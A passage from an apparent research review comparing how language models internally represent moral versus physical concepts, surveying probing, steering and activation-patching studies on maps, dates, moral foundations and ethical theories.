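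An earlier write-up, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), reported nearly the same headline figure, but from comparing scenarios in pairs. Its best result for single scenarios was 68%. In the 2024 paper, single scenarios reached 74%, and using pairs gave only a small advantage. The 2024 results still support the main finding, but not the claim that models do much better when comparing scenarios.

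The classifier multiplies the difference between two scenarios by a set of weights. As in the study of sizes, this is algebraically equivalent to giving each scenario one number and comparing the two. The weights define a single direction, which the first principal component roughly approximates, so the rise from 74% to 82% isn't a sign that wellbeing is spread over hundreds of directions.

The two studies can be compared fairly closely because both read a ranking off frozen embeddings, mostly with linear methods, and both used tests with two possible answers. Accuracy was 88% to 91% for size and at most 82% for pleasantness. But the embedding models were different, and the size probes compared single words after about 100 training examples, while the wellbeing classifier compared whole sentences after about 14,000. Freire and colleagues report no baseline that used only the words. The direction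 they found is also one for valence, in a dataset without the disputed cases. Proponents of the sameness view can claim that a simple value-like quantity has the same linear form as size, but these results don't show whether wrongness does.

### What each view predicts

Later experiments can distinguish the three views only where their predictions differ. In the table below, "pressure" means that a user disputes the model's answer or asks the same question in a loaded way.

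| Test | Sameness | Difference | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | One direction separates right from wrong about as well as one direction ranks objects by size. | Physical quantities have one direction each. Moral directions follow valence, or the speaker, and no single one fits everybody's verdicts. | Some properties in each domain have a clean direction and others have none, depending on how often people write about them. |
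| Use | Steering or deletion changes moral and physical answers to a similar degree. | Moral steering changes the tone of the output or whose opinions it resembles, and leaves no stable standard behind. | Steering works for some concepts in both domains and fails for others. |
| New text | Moral and physical probes lose about the same accuracy. | Moral probes lose more, above all when the new text comes from another culture or community. | Both lose a good deal when the vocabulary changes. |
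| Pressure | The model keeps its moral answers about as firmly as its physical ones. | Moral answers drift towards the user's apparent opinion, and physical answers hold. | Both drift, most of all on matters that people seldom write about. |
| Composition | The parts of a case predict the whole about equally well in both domains. | Physical parts combine by rules that hold for everyone. Moral parts combine differently depending on who is judging. | Both do badly on combinations that people rarely spell out, as BERT did with actions and properties. |

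## Is the information linear, and what does the direction track?

To test whether an encoding is linear, researchers first check that a linear probe predicts the property well on examples outside its training data. They then check that a more flexible probe does little better, because a big improvement would mean that some of the information is encoded nonlinearly. Researchers have run both tests for places and dates, but mostly only the first for moral properties. They also have to rule out that a "moral" direction merely tracks valence, or how positive or negative the text is.

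### Maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected three sets of place names, covering about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. They also collected three sets of names with dates: historical figures with their year of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and newspaper headlines with their publication dates. They ran each name through the model and recorded the activation at its last token.

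Their linear probe was a ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the activation for one name, and the matching row of Y is that name's true latitude and longitude (or date). The first term penalizes wrong predictions and the second penalizes large weights. Without the second term, the regression could fit quirks of its training data, because each activation has thousands of entries.

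To check for nonlinear structure, Gurnee and Tegmark trained a small neural network with 256 hidden units on the same activations. The table gives R² for the largest model on names outside the training set. R² is the share of variation in the true values that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
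|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Dates of headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe never beats the linear probe by more than 0.015, and on three of the six sets it does slightly worse. This is good evidence that the information is linear. The three worse results weaken that evidence, because a nonlinear probe that does worse than a linear one is probably overfitting, and might have found some nonlinear structure with more data.

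The New York result fits the unevenness view. Gurnee and Tegmark expected it because most of the bridges, schools and churches on the New York list are obscure. R² rises from 0.219 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.359 in the largest, but even the largest model encodes the position of a Brooklyn school far less precisely than that of a famous city.

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised an objection to their own result. Suppose the model has no map at all, only a separate feature for each country that is active when a place is in that country. A probe could then construct a map by itself:

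latitude(place) = sum over countries c of latitude(c) × [place is in c]

The bracket is 1 if the place is in country c and 0 otherwise. Marseille and Lille would both get the average latitude of France, although they are about seven degrees apart. R² over the whole world would still be high, because most of the variation in latitude is between countries. The geometry would come from the training labels, and the model would encode only which country each place is in.

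To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with all the places in one country left out, then tested them on those places. The error for each place is the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the error was 0.071 when the training data included the country and 0.164 when it did not. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees. The test does not rule out features for membership in regions that cross national borders.

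The error rose less for dates. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119, and leaving out a decade of songs, films and books raised it only from 0.105 to 0.122.

### What later work changed

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, returned to the same data with the smallest Llama-2 model and a different kind of probe. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's probe also searches for the target. It looks for a smooth function f of the year z that a linear probe can predict as accurately as possible from the activation x:

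f(z) ≈ w·x + b

Next it looks for another function, uncorrelated with the first, and repeats this until nothing more is predictable. If the model stored years along a single straight line, the search would find the year and then stop.

For release dates, the best function was very close to the year itself, which supports the earlier result. The search also found other functions. After a rotation that made each function respond to as narrow a range as possible, the functions roughly picked out decades, from the 1950s to the 2010s. Linear probes predicted these functions with an R² of 0.34 to 0.44, well below the almost 0.8 for the year. For places in the United States, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out individual states. The worry about membership features was therefore partly justified, since the activations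 separate states as well as encoding positions.

Modell describes the resulting shape as a manifold, which for dates is a curve. In his account, an activation is a sum:

x = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + (everything else about the text)

Each u is a direction. The years would lie on a straight line if there were only one term, but with several they lie on a curve through several dimensions. Linear probes can still read each function of the year by projection, so the information is linear in that sense, even though the concept takes up more than one direction.

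Some other follow-ups extend the original finding without testing whether the information is encoded linearly. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) uses a nonlinear probe to recover the coordinates of places with low error. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a nonlinear probe, to measure all the location information in an activation, not just the linear part. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) looks for dates and coordinates in the embeddings that a model outputs, which requires no access to internal layers. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* does report linear encodings, but of where objects are within a described scene.

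### Quantities and circles

Everyday physical knowledge concerns the size and weight of objects more than their latitude. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues found that one number per object captured most of the size information a probe could use. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied price in larger models in *Value Entanglement*. They averaged a model's activations for expensive objects, such as a Fabergé egg, and subtracted the average for cheap ones, such as a plastic Easter egg. They then projected the activations for other objects onto the resulting direction and compared the projections with retail prices. The correlations were 0.77, 0.78 and 0.49 in three models.

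Price is a social fact rather than a physical one, but the result is relevant to both physical and moral knowledge. The researchers gave the method only two categories, yet the direction it found ranked objects by price. A direction built from "right" and "wrong" examples could therefore also carry information about how right or wrong an action is.

Some properties cannot have a single direction, however good the method. Compass headings are an example. A heading of 359 degrees is next to a heading of 1 degree, so a faithful encoding has to form a loop, such as

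(cos θ, sin θ)

Any projection of a loop onto a line gives two different headings the same number. For example, 60 and 300 degrees both project to 0.5 on the first axis. Recovering the heading takes two directions together, so no single direction represents it. Days of the week and hours of the day have the same circular structure. Modell cites growing evidence that models represent many continuous concepts, including numbers and colours, on manifolds that curve through several dimensions.

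The clearest physical example comes not from language models but from video encoders, networks that learn without text by filling in hidden parts of videos. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) generated videos of a rolling ball with known speed and direction, and trained probes on each layer of the encoders. The probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes.

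Direction of motion formed a circle, but the information about it was not confined to two dimensions. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, deleted its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. That took roughly 40 to 50 rounds for direction of motion and about 20 for the distinction between possible and impossible. The number of rounds measures how many separate copies or fragments of the information exist, not how many dimensions a probe needs to read the angle.

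The redundancy affected steering. Pushing along one probe's direction left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from the target, while pushing along all of them together brought it to within half a degree. A probe also measured the outcome, so the failure with one direction is more informative than the success with many. Joseph and colleagues contrast this with language models, where a single direction is often enough to change behaviour.

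In the video model, the directions for motion also had almost no overlap with those that separate possible from impossible events, even though both kinds of information appear at the same depth. A video model can therefore learn about physics without a compact set of physical variables that it reuses across tasks. Language models may differ, but this result weakens the assumption that physical knowledge always has a simple geometry that moral knowledge might lack.

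### Moral directions on ordinary posts

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest test of moral knowledge, using seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each of five moral foundations, they built a direction by subtracting the average activation for breaches of social norms from the average for the foundation's vignettes. They then took Reddit posts that human raters had labelled with a single foundation at high confidence, and tested whether posts about loyalty, for example, projected further along the loyalty direction than posts from a non-moral baseline.

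To compare models whose activations differ in scale, they divided the distance between the two groups of scores by the typical spread within a group:

separation = W₁ / σ

The Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the average amount the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other. The pooled standard deviation, σ, measures the spread of the scores, so a separation of 0.5 means that the groups differ by half a standard deviation.

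Across the 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median separation, at 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, at 0.24. These figures are for the best layer, which the researchers chose using the same posts, so they are somewhat inflated.

All of these separations are small. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, the best possible cut-off would sort about 53% of posts correctly at a separation of 0.16 and 64% at 0.71, while 95% accuracy would require a separation of about 3.3. Yu and colleagues also report how often a randomly chosen labelled post outscores a randomly chosen baseline post. The median was 56% for loyalty and 61% for authority, where chance is 50%.

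Other moral probes do reach such accuracies. In Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, probes for each of six foundations reached 100% at their best layer. These probes used minimal pairs, in which each moral sentence is matched with a neutral one of the same topic, length and structure. For example, if moral content raises a text's projection by 1 unit, and everything else about a Reddit post (topic, slang, mood and so on) moves it by about 2 units, the separation is 0.5. If short sentences in a uniform style vary by only 0.25 units, the same moral content produces a separation of 4, which is enough to classify about 98% of them correctly.

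Reblitz-Richardson also trained and tested the probes on the same kind of sentences, while Yu and colleagues took vectors from one-sentence vignettes and tested them on rambling Reddit posts. Reblitz-Richardson's test had only 16 sentences per foundation, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The near-perfect scores show that moral wording is easy to detect when little else varies, and the Reddit results measure how much of that signal remains when much else varies too.

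We can put the Reddit results on roughly the same scale as the map results. For two groups of equal size, a separation of d corresponds to a share of explained variation of

R² = d² / (d² + 4)

This gives 0.006 for a separation of 0.16 and 0.11 for 0.71, against about 0.9 for places in the world. But the map probes were trained on thousands of place names and tested on others, with no surrounding text, and didn't have to infer a latitude from a Reddit post. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the experimental design rather than the domain.

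Further training changed the moral directions, but not consistently. Instruction tuning increased the separation for care by 0.35 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the strongest separation overall, it reduced the separation for all five foundations. Instruction tuning also made the direction more stable across layers in the smaller Llama model. Moral posts scored lower than the baseline in a third of the base model's layers, but in only 4% after tuning. Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already have moral structure and that later training rearranges it. The base-model results support the first part of that claim, though the structure explains only a little of how real posts differ.

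### Six foundations and what they share

Reblitz-Richardson compared the six probes' directions with one another, mainly in a base model with about 1 billion parameters, to test whether a single detector for moral language could explain the high accuracy of all six.

For each foundation, a probe learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from their 32 neutral counterparts. Its weights, scaled to length 1, gave the foundation's direction. A cosine of 1 between two directions would mean that they were identical, which would suggest a single detector, while a cosine of 0 would mean that the foundations had nothing in common. Because 64 sentences are few for a probe with over 2,000 weights, Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled data and found the directions reasonably stable from the seventh of the model's 16 layers onwards.

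The mean cosine across the 15 pairs was 0.26 in a representative middle layer, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. One way to picture this is to write each direction as a shared part plus a part of its own:

direction of foundation k = √0.26 × (shared axis) + √0.74 × (specific axis k)

If the specific axes are all perpendicular to one another and to the shared axis, any two directions have a cosine of 0.26, and about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six foundations.

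Some of that common part could come from the method, because every probe contrasts something striking with something bland. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained six more probes the same way on non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality of style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013. Each probe reached perfect accuracy at its best layer, so the low cosine isn't due to probes failing to learn.

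A third set of probes shows how easily the method could have gone wrong. When the six non-moral concepts all shared one set of 40 neutral sentences, instead of each having its own matched twins, their mean cosine rose to 0.53. The reason is easy to see with difference-of-means directions. Let a₁ and a₂ be the averages for two unrelated concepts and n the average for the shared neutral set, all perpendicular and of length 1. The directions are a₁ − n and a₂ − n, and

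(a₁ − n)·(a₂ − n) = n·n = 1

Each direction has a squared length of 2, so the cosine is 1/2. The concepts have nothing in common, so this similarity comes entirely from subtracting the same thing from both. The moral probes avoid this problem because each foundation has its own neutral sentences.

Reblitz-Richardson's replication has the same problem. It used 30 of the original moral foundations vignettes and a 7-billion-parameter model, and found a mean cosine of 0.62 between directions in one layer. But it computed these directions with a shared neutral baseline, the same method that raised the cosine between unrelated concepts to 0.53. The directions from the vignettes also had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the directions for the same foundations from the main dataset. Those values are above chance in so many dimensions, but they show that "the care direction" depends heavily on which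 set of sentences about care one uses.

The comparison between 0.26 and 0.013 is also limited because the six foundations all belong to one domain, while tense, topic and sentiment do not. We would expect six related concepts in any domain to share more than six unrelated ones. To test whether moral concepts are special, we would need six related concepts from another domain, such as heavy, hot, large, fast, sharp and loud, each with its own matched twins. That would also be the most direct comparison between moral and physical concepts.

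Reblitz-Richardson found no sign at any layer of the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts (with liberty added to care and fairness). Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Even if the predicted split had ranked first, the p-value would have been 0.10. But the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth, and care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups, were grouped together in 10 of the 16 layers.

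Yu and colleagues reached a similar negative result with different data and measurements. In 12 of their 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was usually far from everything else. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14, as the theory predicts, but so close that the models barely distinguished them.

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They report that several mid-sized models have a hierarchical moral geometry consistent with the theory. They also report that linear methods decode the foundations best in the middle layers, where activations resemble patterns in the human brain's posterior cingulate cortex. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares how similar a model's activations are for different items with how similar those items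 should be under a theory. A geometry can match the theory better than chance on this measure without splitting cleanly into the two predicted groups, so the results may conflict less than the conclusions do.

Yu and colleagues point out that surveys of people do not find the same two groups in every culture, so failing to find them in models would not show that the models have learned morality badly.

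### Wrong, or merely unpleasant?

The six foundation directions share something, but it may be valence or emotional intensity rather than morality. Reblitz-Richardson raises this as the main open objection to the result.

The non-moral control cannot test whether the moral directions overlap because of valence. Only one of its six concepts, sentiment, has any emotional charge. The other five, such as tense, have none, so the six could not have shared an emotional component. The missing control would use several kinds of unpleasant but blameless events, such as toothache, a cancelled holiday and spoiled milk, each with matched neutral sentences. If their directions also had a mean cosine of about 0.26, valence could explain the whole moral result.

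Yu and colleagues scored the emotional tone of their vignettes with VADER, a tool that uses a word list and some rules to rate text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average was −0.19 for authority, −0.07 for care and 0.21 for loyalty, compared with 0.01 for social norms. The wording of the moral vignettes is therefore not uniformly more negative than that of the social norm vignettes. But because VADER relies on a word list, it can easily miss how unpleasant a scene is. Loyalty may have received the most positive score because stories of betrayal mention friends, teams and families.

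Cho and colleagues asked the broader question of whether models represent moral goodness separately from other kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, then made versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05), but in Qwen2.5-7B, projections of the activations onto the moral and grammatical directions correlated at up to 0.75.

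Most of this overlap came from the grammatical direction. At the layer where the overlap peaked, the morality of the act described affected a sentence's position on both directions, whereas grammatical errors affected only its position on the grammatical one. The moral direction therefore seems to track something narrower than general goodness, while the "grammar" direction partly tracks morality. Morality also affected the model's answers when it was asked to rate grammar. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop.

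The moral direction showed no significant correlation with human ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather. This suggests that it isn't simply a general axis for "more" and "less". The experiment is one of the few to apply the same direction to both moral and physical material.

Valence is harder to exclude, because donating a kidney and selling fake medicine differ in emotional tone as well as in morality. Cho and colleagues repeated the sentences with cheap or expensive objects in the background, and in many models, an object's value was tied to the morality of the act beside it. In a supplementary analysis, they separated moral value from valence. The average correlation was 0.48 for morality and 0.28 for valence, and valence had the lower correlation in 27 of 30 comparisons. Valence alone therefore does not seem to explain the overlap between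 morality and price, though 0.28 is too large to dismiss. The analysis also used a single overall moral scale, so it does not show what the six foundation directions have in common.

Researchers already have the tools to settle that question. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes how to build a valence direction from short first-person passages, each written to capture an emotional state. With such a direction v, scaled to length 1, one could remove valence from each foundation direction m:

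m′ = m − (m·v)v

If valence is the axis that the six foundation directions share, each should have a cosine of about √0.26, or 0.51, with the valence direction v, and the cosines among the six should fall to nearly zero after v is subtracted out. If those cosines stay near 0.26, the foundations share something else. The passages used to build v would have to avoid guilt, gratitude and indignation, because a valence direction built from those emotions would itself contain moral information.

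### A coordinate or a boundary

"Linear" has so far meant different things in the two domains. A linear probe for latitude outputs degrees, and moving a given distance along its direction should change the prediction by the same amount anywhere on the map. A probe for moral content only has to put each text on the correct side of a boundary. A text that projects further past the boundary is classified more confidently, but the act it describes need not be worse. For example, a plainly worded account of shoplifting could project further than a euphemistic account of an atrocity.

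The contrast partly reflects what researchers chose to measure. They used regression for latitude, which is a number, and classification for moral labels, which are usually categories. Lepori and colleagues studied physical categories, possible and impossible events, and their probe found a boundary there too. Conversely, Cho and colleagues built a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad acts, and it correlated significantly with people's graded ratings of 464 other scenarios. The direction therefore carries at least some information about how wrong an act is.

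The map is also less like a coordinate system than its high R² suggests. When Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on only the top principal components of the activations, the probes needed far fewer components to recover the rank order of places than to recover their coordinates. Together with the misplaced countries, this suggests that the model encodes the relative positions of places, and that much of the scale comes from fitting the probe's thousands of weights.

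A matching experiment for morality would train a linear regression on ratings of wrongness, report R², and compare it with a nonlinear probe. None of the moral studies above made that comparison, so linearity is still largely an assumption for morality. The experiment should also leave out one moral foundation at a time, as the map experiment left out countries. For example, it could train a probe on cruelty, cheating and betrayal, then test whether the probe ranks acts of disrespect by how wrong people find them. If it does, the model would have something like a single scale of wrongness. But if the probe only recognizes the kinds of wrong in its training data, the scale would come from training the probe rather than from the model, like a map made from a list of countries.

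Human ratings are the only available scale for wrongness, so a probe that predicted them perfectly would show that the model encodes the average judgment of those particular raters. A perfect score would mean more for a probe of latitude, because surveyors can check latitude without asking anyone's opinion.

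## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can show that an activation contains some piece of information, but the later layers determine whether the model's answer depends on it. For a small push of strength α along a direction v, the effect on the answer is roughly

change in answer score ≈ α (g·v)

The answer score might be the log-odds of "yes" against "no". The gradient g lists how fast that score changes as each entry of the activation changes, and it depends on the weights of all the remaining layers. Training a probe does not involve those layers, so the probe's direction need not align with g. If the two are perpendicular, the probe can read a property perfectly even though small changes to the activation along the probe's direction barely change the answer score.

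Suppose the model's answer in the six-sentence toy example depends only on the first entry of the activation, so that g = (1, 0). Moving the acceptable act from (3, 1) to (3, 3), along (0, 1), still raises the trained probe's score from −2 to 2, but the answer score stays at 3. Moving it along the trained probe's weights, (−1, 2), does change the answer score, because those weights include a correction for the first entry. A researcher who steered this way might attribute that change to wrongness, even though wrongness plays no part in this model's answers.

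### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch in a probe that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They instructed the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few components from a stock of 16,384. They ranked the components by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the answer was to each. Only about 12% of the top components appeared in both rankings.

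Next they deleted groups of 16 components and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting components that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, deleting those that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Yet deleting the probe-only group changed the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared group did.

Deleting the probe's whole truth direction still flipped 18% of answers, so the model does use it. Moral probes could have the same mismatch among their components, although this result comes from one model, one layer and one task.

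The flips also went mostly one way. In one run, 86 of 90 went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell. The deletion changed the model's answers without making them more truthful. A moral intervention could similarly push a model towards answering "wrong" to every question without affecting how it tells right from wrong.

### What a steering result has to rule out

A push can change an answer by disrupting the model, so researchers need to compare it with pushes of the same length in random directions. In an activation with 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so a small random push should do almost nothing. If random pushes have large effects, they are too strong for the formula above to hold. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* that random pushes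 reversed about 30% of answers in models that take images as well as text.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, found that strong pushes in random directions lowered models' scores for utilitarian reasoning more than their scores for Kantian reasoning. A random direction could therefore have been mistaken for a Kantian one.

Tests should also cover unrelated abilities, because a model that has stopped working properly will answer everything differently. As a stricter control, Xu and Sun add a vector built in the same way for a rival concept. If a "care" vector and a "loyalty" vector raise the care score equally, neither controls care in particular.

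### Steering moral attitudes

Yu and colleagues steered all 14 of their models along directions for five moral foundations. They measured the effect with a moral questionnaire, the MFQ-2, whose items take ratings from 1 to 5. They computed each rating from the model's probabilities for the five options:

rating = sum over r from 1 to 5 of r × P(r)

They varied the push in seven steps, from −20% to +20% of the typical activation length at that layer, and fitted a straight line to the change in rating. For 68 of the 70 model-foundation pairs, at least one layer gave a nearly linear response (R² of at least 0.90) in the expected direction.

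This count is weaker evidence than it seems. Any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range, and a random direction has an even chance of a positive slope at any one layer. Yu and colleagues tested every layer and kept the one with the steepest slope among those that passed, so random directions might often have passed too. They report no comparison with random directions.

Judging by the slopes, the strongest steering raised ratings by about 0.5 points in the instruction-tuned Mistral model and 0.3 in the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, but by less than 0.1 in the base versions of both. In the Qwen family, by contrast, the base versions were about two to four times as steerable as the tuned ones. In 17 of 20 cases, steering along the ten sparse-autoencoder components closest to a direction had a stronger effect than steering along the direction itself.

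Steering left the models' other abilities mostly intact. Yu and colleagues tested 11 of the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and steering within the main range lowered scores by at most 2.25 percentage points. One tuned Qwen model scored only 26% before any steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its score had little room to fall. The two failures among the 70 combinations came from the same model.

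A vector that made a model agree with every statement would also raise its score on a questionnaire like this. Yu and colleagues handle this problem better when they test whether steering carries over to other value scales. They built a direction that runs from authority to care, gave the steered models Schwartz's questionnaire about personal values, and adjusted the ratings for any general tendency to agree. According to moral psychology, steering towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity.

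The slopes had the predicted sign in 76% of 84 combinations of model and outcome. But some outcomes are averages of others, and the signs within a model tend to be mostly right or mostly wrong, so the results are closer to 14 independent observations than to 84. Most signs were right in 10 of the 14 models, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 9% of the time. On one question about political views, only four models moved as predicted, and four others did not move at all. The evidence for carry-over is therefore suggestive, and stronger in some models than in others.

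For the main questionnaire, Yu and colleagues report how much each direction moves the score for its own moral foundation. We can't tell from these results whether the care direction, for example, would raise the loyalty score just as much.

### Directions that stand in for one another

Xu and Sun tested this kind of specificity for two ethical theories. Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. Both might tell someone not to deceive a friend, but for different reasons. To build a vector for each theory, Xu and Sun took a model's average activation when it was instructed to apply the theory and subtracted its average under a neutral instruction. They then used these vectors to steer three tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on new dilemmas. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for Kantian reasoning and,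 separately, for utilitarian reasoning.

Asking for a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score relative to its rival's by between 0.75 and 1 point. But steering with the two vectors produced scores within a few hundredths of a point of each other. At the stronger setting of the main experiment, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word.

The geometry helps explain why. We can write the Kantian and utilitarian vectors as

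v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

where s is the part they share. The part that distinguishes them, d, accounted for only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length, so the two vectors were roughly 30 degrees apart. The shared part resembled the vector for an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical theory. Steering along d alone separated the theories better. But as long as the output stayed coherent, it achieved at most four tenths of what the prompt achieved.

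Xu and Sun built vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone in the same way, and each moved answers towards its own tone, so the method can separate some rivals. More elaborate edits may also separate ethical theories. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) reports that blocking a rival theory's pathways where they diverge from the intended theory's increases the intended kind of reasoning. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reports that a direction for rule-based versus consequence-based framing changes models' behaviour.

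*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* is a broader study, covering 13 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and six moral systems. Each moral system had its own direction, but when the researchers intervened, one system's direction could substitute for another's, though not always equally well. The researchers conclude that the moral signal these models use lies in a small shared space of "endorsement", within which the moral systems differ. Steering changed what the models endorsed about as often as it changed which moral system they emphasized.

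Directions can differ and still have the same effect if the later layers respond only to what they share. Suppose g lies along s and d is perpendicular to it. Then

g·v_K = g·s = g·v_U

The six foundation directions that Reblitz-Richardson measured have an average pairwise cosine of 0.26. If a model responded only to the axis they share, a push along any of the six would have about half the effect of an equal push along that axis (√0.26 ≈ 0.51). The choice of foundation would then make no difference, even though probes could still tell the six apart perfectly.

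### The same information before and after tuning

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Decoded but Unused*, compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B. They wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each of 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. For example, one version of a mass killing takes the perspective of the man who carries it out, and another takes that of a refugee child. They then asked the models whether the actions were justified and measured the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

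Probes distinguished sympathetic from condemning accounts with 92% accuracy in the base model and 97% in the tuned one. But in the base model, switching from the condemning account to the sympathetic one raised the log-odds of "Yes" by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the tuned model, the same switch raised them by 12.18, which multiplies the odds by nearly 200,000.

Konrad and colleagues also measured the cosine between the framing direction (the sympathetic average minus the condemning one) and the vector that separates "Yes" from "No" at the output. At layer 25 it was 0.04 in the base model and 0.31 in the tuned one. The rise to 0.31 matters more than the exact ratio (8.4 before rounding), because the base figure is close to what unrelated directions would give. But the cosine does not predict the size of the effect. A tuned Llama model had a cosine of 0.25, but its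 log-odds moved by only 3.6.

To test whether the tuned model uses the framing, they ran it on one account while replacing its activation at layer 20 with the activation from the opposite account. This technique is called activation patching. They scored it by how much of the gap between the two verdicts it reproduced:

recovery = (patched − original) / (other account − original)

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it did as much as replacing the whole account. Recovery was 0.89 when the replacement came from the condemning account and 0.52 when it came from the sympathetic one. The model leans towards condemnation anyway, which may explain the difference. In another test, the researchers disabled ten attention heads, units that bring in information from other tokens. This removed 59% of the framing effect, while disabling ten random heads left it almost unchanged.

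These interventions cover only the tuned model. For the base model, the main evidence that framing has no effect is that the answer doesn't change. But a base model only continues text, so a "Yes" after a question may not express a verdict. The model could still use the framing to predict what happens next in the story, which a yes-or-no question would not detect.

The tuned model does not seem to be reacting to pleasant wording in general, because the cosine at layer 25 was only 0.02 for positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. This makes the experiment one of the better controls for valence among the moral experiments. However, the model uses the narrator's presentation of an act, and the act is the same in both accounts. This fits the difference view but does not settle the question, because a sympathetic account also gives reasons that a fair judge would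 consider.

Tuned models from three families all showed the framing effect, but the researchers tested the base version of only one, Gemma-3-4B. Yu and colleagues found that tuning made Qwen models harder to steer, so it probably doesn't always strengthen the link between moral information and answers. In the 13-model study, base models also had the shared endorsement space, and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) reshaped it more than later training on preferences did. Together, these results suggest that tuning makes answers depend more on moral information the base model already has in some families, and less in others.

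### Moving coordinates and objects

An, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran comparable interventions on spatial tasks in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*. In one task, a model follows a series of moves, rotations and reflections and picks the final coordinates. In another, it follows a series of turns and picks the direction it ends up facing.

For the coordinate task, they patched in middle-layer activations for a different position. The model's answers shifted towards those implied by the new position, most strongly in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the last layers. This is close to an intervention on a number. But many of the model's errors were arithmetical, so its success may depend as much on skill with numbers as on knowledge of space.

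Deleting spatial components found with a sparse autoencoder lowered accuracy by 14.5% on the coordinate task and by 29% on the direction task, while deleting non-spatial components made almost no difference. The direction result is less reliable, because no model scored above 28% on that task and guessing among four directions gives 25%. The 29% must therefore be a relative drop, perhaps from 28% to 20%. Linear probes also found almost no trace of the direction in the activations. Deleting components from a model that is already guessing may change which answers it gives, but it cannot remove an ability the model never showed. The coordinate result is more reliable, because the tuned Qwen model scored 62% in English and a probe could partly read the coordinates (R² of 0.40).

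Kang and colleagues steered the positions of objects in 11 vision-language models. They placed rendered objects on a four-by-four grid and recorded the activation for each object's name in a question about the image. From each activation they subtracted that object's average over all 16 positions, then they averaged the results over many objects to get one vector per position. This is essentially the same difference-of-means method that the moral studies use.

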